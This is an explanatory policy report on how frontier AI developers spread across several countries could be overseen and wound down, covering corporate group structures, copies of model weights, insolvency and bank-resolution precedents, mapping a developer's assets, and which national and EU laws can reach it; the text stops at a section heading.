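# Overseeing and Winding Down Frontier AI Developers That Span Several Countries

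## What winding down an AI developer involves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Winding one down means ending its business in a planned way: closing its services or handing them over, selling what has value, paying creditors as far as the money goes, and deciding what happens to the models. Most of this applies to any company, but it is harder for these developers because they work in several countries, each with its own courts and regulators, and because their main asset, the trained model, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. No country appears to have a law written for this purpose. The nearest precedents are ordinary insolvency law and the rules for failing banks that governments wrote after the 2008 financial crisis.

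### Companies, weights and copies

A large developer is usually a group made up of a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. Each company is a separate legal person with its own directors, contracts and debts. In a hypothetical group with a parent in the United States, a research company in London, a data centre company in Norway and a sales company in Dublin, the London company would employ the British researchers and owe them their wages. The parent would not owe those wages unless it had promised to pay them. This follows from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put into it but are not responsible for its debts. The rule protects a parent company just as it protects a private investor with a few shares.

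Such a group makes weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting these numbers until the model performs well. To serve the trained model, the developer loads a copy of the weights onto chips in a data centre, and the chips compute an answer to each customer's request. Serving costs money for as long as there are customers, but finished weights cost almost nothing to keep. A large model's weights take up on the order of a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive.

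Suppose a US court puts the hypothetical parent company into liquidation, the process in which an outsider sells a company's assets and pays its creditors. The parent's shares in the London, Norwegian and Dublin companies become assets for sale, but those companies keep operating. The Norwegian company still has its staff and its electricity contract. The model on its servers keeps answering requests until someone with authority over that company switches it off or the supplier cuts the power, and the weights remain on the disks even after that.

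Outsiders may hold copies too. Developers rent servers from cloud companies in many countries, and a business partner can have its own rights. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property stopped being exclusive when the two companies renegotiated their partnership, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*. Whether such a licence outlives the company that granted it depends on the contract and the applicable insolvency law. Some developers also publish weights for anyone to download, and closing the developer would not retrieve those copies. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

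### Four ways it can start

The cause of a wind-down largely settles who is in charge of it, how much time they have and whether any money is left.

Insolvency is the familiar reason for winding down a company. A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. The obvious way for an AI developer to become insolvent is through its computing bills. Developers sign contracts for chips and data centres years ahead, expecting revenue to have grown by the time they must pay. If it has not, they cannot pay their suppliers.

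People raise this possibility about OpenAI in particular because the sums are so large. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to the press reports that Dina (2026) gathers in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss had been $10.1 billion in the second quarter, so it grew more slowly than revenue, falling from 150% of revenue to 109%. The adjusted figures leave out some costs. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter, which presumably includes those costs. Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

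OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing" in a statement to Forlini. Its annualised revenue, an informal measure that projects recent sales over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The company has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in the Hindustan Times. In April the Journal had reported that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, feared OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, responded "This is ridiculous" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it reportedly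 expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. If most of the $130 billion is cash, which the reports do not specify, it would cover nearly three more years at that rate. These figures explain why people ask what a failure would look like, but they are not evidence that OpenAI will fail.

A government may order even a well-funded developer to stop, as in the June 2026 order to Anthropic. At first this is easier to manage than an insolvency, because the company still has its staff, bank account and managers to carry out the order. But the company loses the income from any service it has to halt while still having to pay for its computing contracts, so a long enough order could also lead to insolvency.

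Sometimes a government objects to a company's owner or buyer rather than to its business, and may block a sale or force the owner to give up a company it has already bought. A recent example is Manus, a maker of AI agents, whose sale to Meta drew objections from China. A forced separation doesn't require shutting anything down, but the two businesses are hard to disentangle when staff have moved between them, engineers on both sides have read the same code, and each side may have kept a copy of the weights.

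Finally, a developer can close voluntarily. No frontier developer appears to have done so, but Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, posted on AI risk forums, argues that one should, and that it should announce it closed because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Developers commonly reply that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Dickens answers that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business for this reason, governments would start to take the danger seriously and other developers would see that coordination might be possible. Dickens does not expect good regulation to follow directly, and claims only that closing is better than racing to build AI while doing some safety research. Closing would end the company's safety research, but Dickens thinks little would be lost because that research hardly reduces the risk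 of an AI takeover. The post also offers a variant in which the company stops building models and spends its whole remaining budget on safety and coordination.

Readers of Dickens's post raised practical objections. Shareholders might refuse, a more pressing concern for Anthropic since it listed on the stock market in November. Rivals might hire the staff and take the intellectual property. The US government might demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds and pass them to another contractor. One reader expected a competitor to use the closure to advertise its own product as safer. Dickens believes closure would be legal for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit), but is unsure about OpenAI. Dickens puts the chance of any developer shutting itself down at "minimal".

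The argument about signals is hard to judge because it depends on how governments would react to something without precedent. The objection about the weights is stronger. If a company closes before settling who may take its weights, it may stop only its own work. Another reader suggested that a developer could stop training bigger models and keep serving the ones it has. That would spare customers and preserve income, but it would probably give up much of the shock that Dickens relies on.

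### Insolvency and resolution

Ordinary insolvency law exists to pay creditors as much as possible, in a fixed order. A court or a professional administrator takes control of the company or supervises it, a stay halts the creditors' separate lawsuits, and the assets generally go to whoever pays most. Customers who depend on the company's service have little standing beyond, at best, a creditor's claim for whatever they paid in advance. If an administrator keeps a loss-making service open for the public's benefit, creditors can object that this spends money they would otherwise receive. Unless another law prevented it, an AI developer's model weights would also go to the highest bidder.

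Resolution is a wind-down or restructuring that a public authority runs with special powers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, adopted the international standard for banks in 2011. The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014) sets out what governments should do to meet it. The authority should be able to step in before the bank's debts exceed its assets. It can then replace the managers and transfer the parts that the public needs to a buyer, or to a temporary "bridge" company, without the consent of shareholders or creditors. The rest of the bank closes.

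Resolution is meant to make shareholders and creditors bear losses as they would in insolvency, according to the FSB's *Effective Resolution Regimes and Policies*. The service keeps running for the public, which should not have to pay for a rescue.

Governments arrived at this after finding in 2008 that they had nothing like it. When a large bank failed, a country such as Britain could either let it collapse into a disorderly insolvency or rescue it with public money. *Ending too big to fail* estimates that British taxpayers ended up exposed to £1,162 billion. International banks were a further problem, because they moved money freely between countries while they were healthy, but national authorities dealt with them separately once they were not. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, called them "international in life, but national in death", a phrase the Bank's later speech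 *Resolution and future of finance* repeats. Icelandic banks, for example, had taken deposits in Britain and the Netherlands and moved the money to Reykjavík, which left the two host countries out of pocket, according to The National. National crisis rules dealt mainly with domestic failures and aimed to limit losses at home, according to the *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2009) from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors.

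Banks are an imperfect guide to AI developers. A failed bank's depositors mainly need a record of what the bank owes them and money to back it, and another bank can take over both in a weekend. An AI service needs particular weights, the chips to run them and engineers who know the system. Transferring the weights also leaves a copy on the old servers until somebody erases it, which doesn't happen with deposits. AI developers and their customers also lack the protection that banks and their depositors get from deposit insurance and emergency central bank lending.

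### What a wind-down should achieve

Three aims give a way to judge the choices that come up in any wind-down of a frontier developer, whatever started it:

- Weights stay secure. Every copy has a known holder, and none reaches someone who should not have it, whether through theft, a careless sale or a departing employee.
- Critical services end without sudden harm. A critical service is one whose sudden end would seriously hurt people other than the developer and its investors. Most chatbot subscriptions would not qualify.
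- Losses fall on those who took the risk. Shareholders lose first, then lenders and suppliers who gave credit. Taxpayers should not pay, nor, as far as possible, should users.

The aims about services and losses come from bank resolution. Securing the weights has no real counterpart there.

It is uncertain whether governments would hold to the rule on losses. In late 2025 Friar suggested a federal "backstop" for OpenAI. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, and Altman withdrew the suggestion. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that a rescue was ever likely. The US government rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 to protect jobs, and Lockheed in 1971 for its military value. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and other firms could reuse much of what it would leave behind, such as data centres and skilled staff. Yet Leicht also finds it hard to see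 how the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's failure, given how many deals tie the company to others, and fear of that kind of wider collapse leads to rescues. Leicht's list of reusable assets omits the model weights, which are dangerous because they are the easiest asset to reuse.

The aims can conflict within hours. Suppose a hospital uses a developer's model to pick out urgent referrals, and the model runs on rented servers in the hospital's country. The developer becomes insolvent on a Friday. If the authorities erase the servers that night, nobody can steal the weights from them, but on Saturday morning the hospital has too few people to sort the referrals by hand. If the authorities instead keep the service running for three months while the hospital finds another supplier, the weights could still be stolen during that time, and the engineers with access to them have little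 reason to stay and may be owed wages.

Somebody also has to pay for the three months. If the insolvent company pays, its creditors recover less than they would from an immediate closure. If the hospital's government pays, taxpayers are covering a risk that investors took. The authorities could ease the conflict, at some cost, by keeping one well-guarded copy running only for hospitals and erasing all the others, provided that someone has the legal power to order this in the country where the servers are.

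## Mapping where the developer is

An order to erase all but one copy of a model does little unless somebody knows where the copies are. Since the 2008 crisis, supervisors have made large banks submit charts of their companies, accounts and contracts, so an authority that takes over a failing bank already has a map of it. No authority appears to have a similar map of an AI developer. A supervisor watching a healthy group and an administrator closing a failed one both need to draw that map first.

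The map needs five layers, because each kind of record covers only part of the group.

| Layer | Records that prove it | Who holds the records | What people usually miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal entities and owners | Company registers, subsidiary lists, share registers | Registrars, securities regulators, the company's lawyers | Small subsidiaries, control by contract, intellectual property that belongs to a different company from the staff who made it |
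| People with essential knowledge | Payrolls, employment contracts, lists of who can reach the weights | Each employing company, tax authorities, the security team | Staff whom one company pays and another relies on, contractors, engineers at suppliers |
| Computing sites and their owners | Land registers, leases, chip loans, power contracts | Land registries, landlords, lenders, utilities | Separate owners for the building, the chips and the storage |
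| Copies of the weights | Storage inventories, transfer logs, records of encryption keys | The security team, cloud companies | Serving copies at cloud companies, backups, half-trained and compressed versions |
| Contracts, debts and cash, by entity | Signed contracts, loan agreements, bank statements | Finance teams, lenders, banks | Guarantees between group companies, cash that lenders have a claim on |

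An investigator should be able to trace any copy of the model's weights to the servers that store it, the owner of those servers, the contract under which the developer rents them, and the company within the developer's group that signed the contract. If any of these links is missing, the investigator won't know whom to ask to switch the copy off.

### Companies and owners

A company that sells shares to the American public files a list of its subsidiaries with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A typical list, from the tax advisory firm Andersen Group (2025), gives each subsidiary's name and place of incorporation but nothing about its staff, assets or debts. SEC rules also let a company leave out subsidiaries that together make up less than about a tenth of the group's assets or income. The list could therefore lawfully omit a small foreign subsidiary that holds only a backup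 of the weights.

Company registers fill some of the gaps. Companies House in Britain publishes each company's directors, accounts, main owners and secured lenders for free. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, shows the public little beyond a company's name, its formation date and the agent who accepts legal papers for it.

Searching by name can also mislead. The California Secretary of State's register lists "MW HOF Anthropic LLC", formed in Delaware, with an office in Los Angeles. Another firm manages it, and its mail goes to the attention of "Late Stage Venture", so it is probably a vehicle investors used to buy Anthropic shares.

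Identification numbers are more reliable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares, lists the parent as Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation with the tax number 86-1696045. The same number appears on Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025), an annual return about its staff retirement plan, and links the plan to the parent. The head office address in the share filing is less useful for a visit because it is a San Francisco mail drop popular with start-ups, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

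The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, because it can appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft said it would hold about 27% of the corporation after the October 2025 restructuring (Vaithyanathan 2026, *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*). A chart of shareholdings would show that stake but not Microsoft's computing contracts or its licence to OpenAI's technology. These also gave Microsoft influence, though competition authorities have mostly judged that this influence falls short of control.

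Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. A British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, employs many of the division's London staff, and its accounts at Companies House have included income from research for other Alphabet companies. Much of the division works for Google in California and elsewhere, so closing the British company would interrupt work on Gemini without ending it. In arrangements like this, the company that pays for the research usually gets the rights to it, but who owns the London researchers' work depends on the group's internal contracts, which no register publishes.

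Chinese developers with foreign investors often have a parent in the Cayman Islands. Annual reports to the SEC from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, describe a Cayman company that owns most of its mainland Chinese businesses through a chain of holding companies. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet services, so Chinese individuals and companies own the firms licensed to provide them. Alibaba controls those firms by contract, so a chart of its shareholdings would leave them out.

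A liquidator of such a Cayman parent would have to replace the directors of the companies below it one level at a time. Meanwhile, a mainland company's registered legal representative, or whoever has its official seal, could keep signing documents in its name.

Tax authorities already have something close to this layer of the map. Under rules from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a multinational group with revenue of at least €750 million files a yearly report that lists each of its companies and their main activities, including whether they hold intellectual property. The report also gives revenue, profit and staff numbers for each country. Governments exchange these reports but have agreed to use them only for tax purposes, so an AI supervisor would probably need new law and new agreements between governments to see them. The reports also leave out cash balances and model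 weights.

### People, sites and copies

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An orderly closure would depend on far fewer people, such as the engineers who keep the service running and those who control the encryption keys. A list of access rights is a better guide to who these people are than a payroll, which shows who employs them, and the two often link the same person to different companies. For example, a researcher on the British subsidiary's payroll may administer servers for the American parent. If the British company fails and its liquidator dismisses the staff, the parent loses its server administrator through a decision it did not make.

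Staff also depend on the models. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint's report on the filing. If engineers no longer know most of that code well, they may struggle to maintain it once the model is shut down. A wind-down team might then need to keep an internal copy running after the last customer has left.

Other companies often own the computing sites. The asset manager Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, would own a new data centre business, Theseus Infrastructure, and lease the buildings to Anthropic. A land register would show the landlord and might not list the developer.

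The chips can have yet another owner. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If a cloud company has borrowed against its chips and cannot repay, its lender may be able to seize them while the developer is still solvent. For security, the most important entry on the map is the owner of the storage drives that hold the model weights.

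A developer's own inventory of its model copies is likely to miss some. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* reports, citing Reuters, that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Serving those customers requires copies of Claude in data centres that Anthropic does not run. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff operate in every region where it offers the service, and the model's maker cannot access those accounts. Anthropic could ask Amazon to delete such a copy but could not delete it itself.

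It is also hard to say what counts as a copy. Training leaves checkpoints, which are versions saved before the model was finished, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model. Engineers also make compressed versions that are cheaper to run. A version that a customer has adapted still contains most of the original. A list of files named after the released model would miss all of these.

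Copies in use are the easiest to find, because they need expensive chips that somebody is billed for. An idle one-terabyte backup costs roughly $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices, which nobody would notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions on computing. An investigator can compare the developer's inventory with storage bills, transfer logs and records of who has used each encryption key. A mismatch may reveal a forgotten copy, but the comparison can't prove that no others exist, since a thief or a careless engineer may have used a route that nobody logged.

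### Contracts, debts and cash

Published accounts usually show the group as if it were one company. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of those commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, so the cash would cover the first year's payments almost twice. Other reports on the filing give total commitments from $518 billion upwards, presumably because they count different contracts.

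These totals don't show which company has the money or signed the contracts, and in a wind-down each company is liable only for its own debts. 24 Chasa reports that about 80% of the $518 billion is under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. If the parent signed all of those contracts, the suppliers could be very large creditors of the parent but have no claim on a foreign subsidiary, unless that subsidiary gave a guarantee.

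Customers' claims also depend on which company they contracted with. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* define "Anthropic" as Anthropic, PBC, so an American school that wanted its money back would have a claim against the parent. Customers in Europe have generally contracted with an Irish subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, and would claim against that company.

Some companies appear on almost every layer. Amazon owns Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the price of the November listing, has a $110 billion computing contract with Anthropic, sells access to Claude and stores copies of the weights. Google is in much the same position. In a wind-down, each would be a shareholder losing its investment and a supplier trying to get paid. Each would also hold the weights, the asset everyone else was worried about, and might want to buy them.

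A subsidiary can look richer than it is when it holds shares in its parent. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the company, into a wholly owned subsidiary called the Public Benefit Fund. At the listing price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. If Anthropic failed, the shares would be worth little or nothing, and creditors who had counted on the fund would recover little from it.

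Pledges of cash are easy to overlook. American lenders record their claims on most business equipment in public state registers, and British lenders register theirs at Companies House. But a lender normally secures a claim on an American bank account through an agreement with the bank that nobody has to publish. An administrator may learn of the claim only when the bank refuses a payment.

### Who can decide to close or sell

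Under Delaware law, dissolving a company or selling substantially all of its business normally requires approval from both the board and the holders of a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, different people control these two approvals.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Unless the company's charter adds further conditions, the founders and the directors elected by the trust could each block a sale or closure that the other group wanted. Public shareholders could not block one as long as the founders agreed among themselves.

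The board usually doesn't need a shareholder vote to file for bankruptcy, or to sell one subsidiary or older model that isn't most of the business. Managers ordinarily decide whether to stop a service. The trustees cannot order a stop themselves, because the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the chief executive refused to stop the service, the trustees could replace their directors with people willing to dismiss him, but that might take too long in an emergency.

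Four founders can together decide how to vote the founders' share. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, which the public owns. If the founders split over a proposal to close on safety grounds, the decision would therefore fall to ordinary investors, who would probably reject it if they expected to lose their money. The founders may have less to lose in future, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Each can give away 98% without losing a say over the founders' share.

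The founders' control starts to lapse when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. A 450-day transition follows before the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes about eighteen months, so nobody could count on it to settle who is in charge during a crisis.

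The rules have also changed often, so a map should be dated. The trust dates from 2023, but its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to Kingston, who researches business ethics. Anthropic's first draft of the share filing had no founders' share, and a later draft added it, according to a comparison of the versions in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). On thezvi's reading of the final terms, founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

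A board may be unable to use its formal powers if staff and investors object. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's employees objected, and Altman returned within five days, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. A board that voted to close a developer would face the same groups, and they would have more to lose. It would also need many of those employees to carry out the closure, which is another reason to identify them in advance.

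Today, OpenAI's foundation could replace directors of the corporation who refused to close or sell the company. OpenAI's structure also rests on an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the structure got in the way of a share listing. Alphabet's management could close Google DeepMind without a shareholder vote because the division is only part of the business, although Alphabet's two founders have long held most of the votes that elect its board. A partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of Alibaba's directors.

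### Example Group, an invented developer

Real groups publish too little to fill in all five layers. Example Group is an invented developer with round figures, and its map is complete:

| Company | What it does | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent, incorporated in Delaware | Trains the models and signs the computing contracts | $4.5bn, of which $3.5bn is pledged to lenders |
| Irish subsidiary | Sells to customers in Europe | $0.9bn |
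| UK subsidiary | Employs researchers | None |
| Singapore subsidiary | Sells to customers in Asia | $0.6bn |

The parent trains models at one site in Texas and one in the United Arab Emirates. The group has no subsidiary in the Emirates, so the parent uses that site under a contract with a local owner.

Example Group has twelve copies of its weights, counting each full set at one site or in one cloud account as one copy, however many chips load it. Two are at the training sites and two are backups. The other eight serve customers from data centres that belong to three cloud companies. If the security team listed only the copies that its own staff manage, it could report four and miss the other eight.

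Example Group would announce $6.0 billion of cash in its accounts. Lenders have a claim on $3.5 billion of the parent's money, which leaves the parent $1.0 billion to spend. The other $1.5 billion belongs to the subsidiaries in Ireland and Singapore, whose own creditors come first. The UK company has researchers to pay and no cash. If the parent stopped sending it money, it could miss its next payroll while the group still appeared to have billions.

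## Finding which authorities can act, and where none can

A map like Example Group's shows an official where each company, server and copy is, but not whether the official has the power to act on them. A state's law applies to a company only if the two have a link the law recognises, such as an office or customers in the country. Even then, the state can send inspectors or police only within its own borders. The EU can lawfully fine a Californian company that has no property in Europe, but it could collect the money only if the company paid willingly or American courts helped, and those courts seldom enforce foreign fines. An authority therefore needs both a link that makes its law apply and something within its reach, such as a bank account, a server or the company's access to local customers.

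### Six kinds of link

| Link | A law that uses it | Whom it reaches | How a group could fall outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation | Delaware's corporation statute | A company formed there, wherever it works | Form the important company elsewhere, or move its registration |
| Local establishment | The EU's data protection regulation | A company with an office or other stable base in the EU | Close the office and sell from abroad, though sales can bring it back in |
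| Sales to local users | The EU AI Act | Whoever puts a model on the EU market, from any country | Block European users |
| Computers on the territory | New York's RAISE Act, in part; EU energy rules | Developers of models that run in New York; owners and operators of EU data centres | Rent computers somewhere else |
| Nationality of people with access | US export controls | Anyone in the US who shows controlled technology to a foreign national | Give the work to citizens and permanent residents |
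| Origin of the technology | US and Chinese export controls | People who hold the technology after it has left the country | Build on technology from elsewhere; under US rules, publishing it usually works too |

The state where a company is incorporated has the most power over it, but only over that one company. Delaware's Court of Chancery can, at the request of the state's attorney general, revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its corporate powers and appoint a receiver to wind up its affairs. In Britain, a minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest. Either power could close a developer, but neither statute has provisions on model weights or critical services.

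A state has physical control over the computers on its territory, since police with a court order can disconnect a server even if its user has no company in the country. Most law about data centres, however, has other purposes and binds the owner of the building. For example, EU rules require data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy consumption, but the reports do not include which models run there.

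Nationality and origin both come from export control. If a British researcher in San Francisco opens a controlled file, US law treats that as an export to Britain. Origin can still matter after a company has left. China objected to Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, although Manus had already moved from China to Singapore.

A state could also claim power over any developer whose models harm people there. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggested in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that a British law cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Such a clause would apply even to a developer with no British office, customers or servers. Caputo and colleagues meant it as an emergency backstop and wanted Britain to rely on foreign regulators' assurances where possible.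 Britain has not passed such a law, and would still need something within its reach to enforce one against.

### The EU's link through the market

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also demand to evaluate the model.

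The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). American state laws start at 10²⁶, ten times as many. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's stricter duties but have no duties under those state laws.

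A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the Commission on its behalf. The provider may choose its own Irish subsidiary or hire an outside firm. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, and hands over information on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Commission why. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

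In a wind-down, the representative would be useful for receiving correspondence and keeping records, but it could not switch anything off because its mandate gives it no control over servers. If the representative were an outside firm, it would probably also stop working once the parent stopped paying, around the time the Commission would start asking questions.

### Thresholds in California and New York

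California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, classify developers based on training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

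Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller developers mainly have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. A third law, Illinois's SB 315, adds outside audits to the same transparency duties, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

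Suppose that one company trains a model above the compute threshold and another sells it. Neither company earns $500 million, so whether the trainer counts as large depends on how the two are related:

| Arrangement | Trainer's revenue | Seller's revenue | Is the trainer "large"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner controls both, and each has its own customers | $300m | $400m | Yes, at $700m together |
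| The trainer owns 40% of the seller but does not control it | $300m | $400m | No, because only its own $300m counts |
| One owner controls both, and the seller pays the trainer a $200m licence fee out of its revenue | $200m | $450m | Unclear: $650m if the two figures are added, $450m if payments inside the group don't count |

It is unclear whether the licence fee counts towards the threshold, because the laws do not specify whether to exclude payments between affiliates, as accountants do in a group's consolidated accounts. A group near the threshold would presumably argue for excluding them, which gives a lower figure.

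The affiliate rule counts all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. A laboratory with no customers therefore counts as large if it belongs to a carmaker with billions in sales. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have left out any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The state laws apply their lighter duties to frontier developers regardless of revenue.

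The compute test has no equivalent affiliate rule. The test in SB 53 is based on the operations that a "person" used, and each company in a group is a separate legal person. If one subsidiary trained a model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and a sister company improved it with another 0.5 × 10²⁶, the model would be over the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company would have used that many operations itself. A court might well treat the two as a single trainer, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

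New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The definitions in California's SB 53 contain no such limit, so the outcome of a dispute over a distant developer would depend on general American rules about how far a state's laws and courts can reach.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can keep its most capable model for its own staff, for instance to write code or help design the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how such internal use is treated under the EU AI Act and its code of practice, SB 53, RAISE, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Internal use can be riskier than a public release, because staff often use versions that will comply with any request and may connect them to the company's code and training systems.

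Kwon and Casper found that it is often unclear whether the rules apply to models used only inside the company. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but for general-purpose models its main test is whether the provider has placed the model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into a system in service. If courts accept that reading, the Act would cover most internal models. SB 53 and RAISE require a review before a large developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The federal bill counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody, so its ban on unapproved deployment could not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

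The rules also suit models that change at each release better than models that change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then trains on its own data throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change minor, it has not had to disclose anything. The next quarterly report to California or New York would contain a summary but not the test results behind it.

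Regulators may not know that an internal model exists. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights from any covered developer, but they would first have to find out who was covered, and an internal model has no customers or reviews to alert them. RAISE partly addresses this by making large developers register every two years, though the register doesn't include their internal models. California has no register.

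This analysis covers legal texts as they stood in January 2026 and doesn't show that any developer has used the gaps. The gaps matter in a wind-down because a model becomes internal when its service closes. If the wind-down team keeps a copy running, authorities that relied on sales to supervise the model lose their clearest link to it.

### Moving abroad

If a law applies to a company because of its location, the company can try to move. The Atlantic Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to get around export controls (*Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, 2026). After Israeli controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.

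The Atlantic Council sees the same pattern among buyers of AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely links to China's military, but US export law did not stop their Singapore subsidiaries from buying AI services from OpenAI and Google. The Council proposes regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one market, and tracking the people behind them when they reappear under a new company name.

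How far this applies to a frontier developer depends on which part of the developer would move. A spyware vendor needs skilled engineers and ordinary computers, so it can reopen in another country within weeks. A frontier training site may need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and a replacement takes years to build. The chips may also need an export licence. A developer that fled its home country would probably have to leave its largest sites behind.

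It could take the trained model, however. A single server with eight current AI chips has roughly 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to load a one-terabyte model, and draws about 14 kilowatts. A data centre could hold thirty of these servers and stay under the EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. Thirty servers could not serve a mass market, but they could keep a dangerous model available to a small group of people. The spyware comparison is therefore weak for training but fairly strong for existing models and the sales and holding companies around them. A developer can also rent its next training site abroad while it is in good standing at home, as Example Group does in the Emirates.

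### Regulating the company instead of the model

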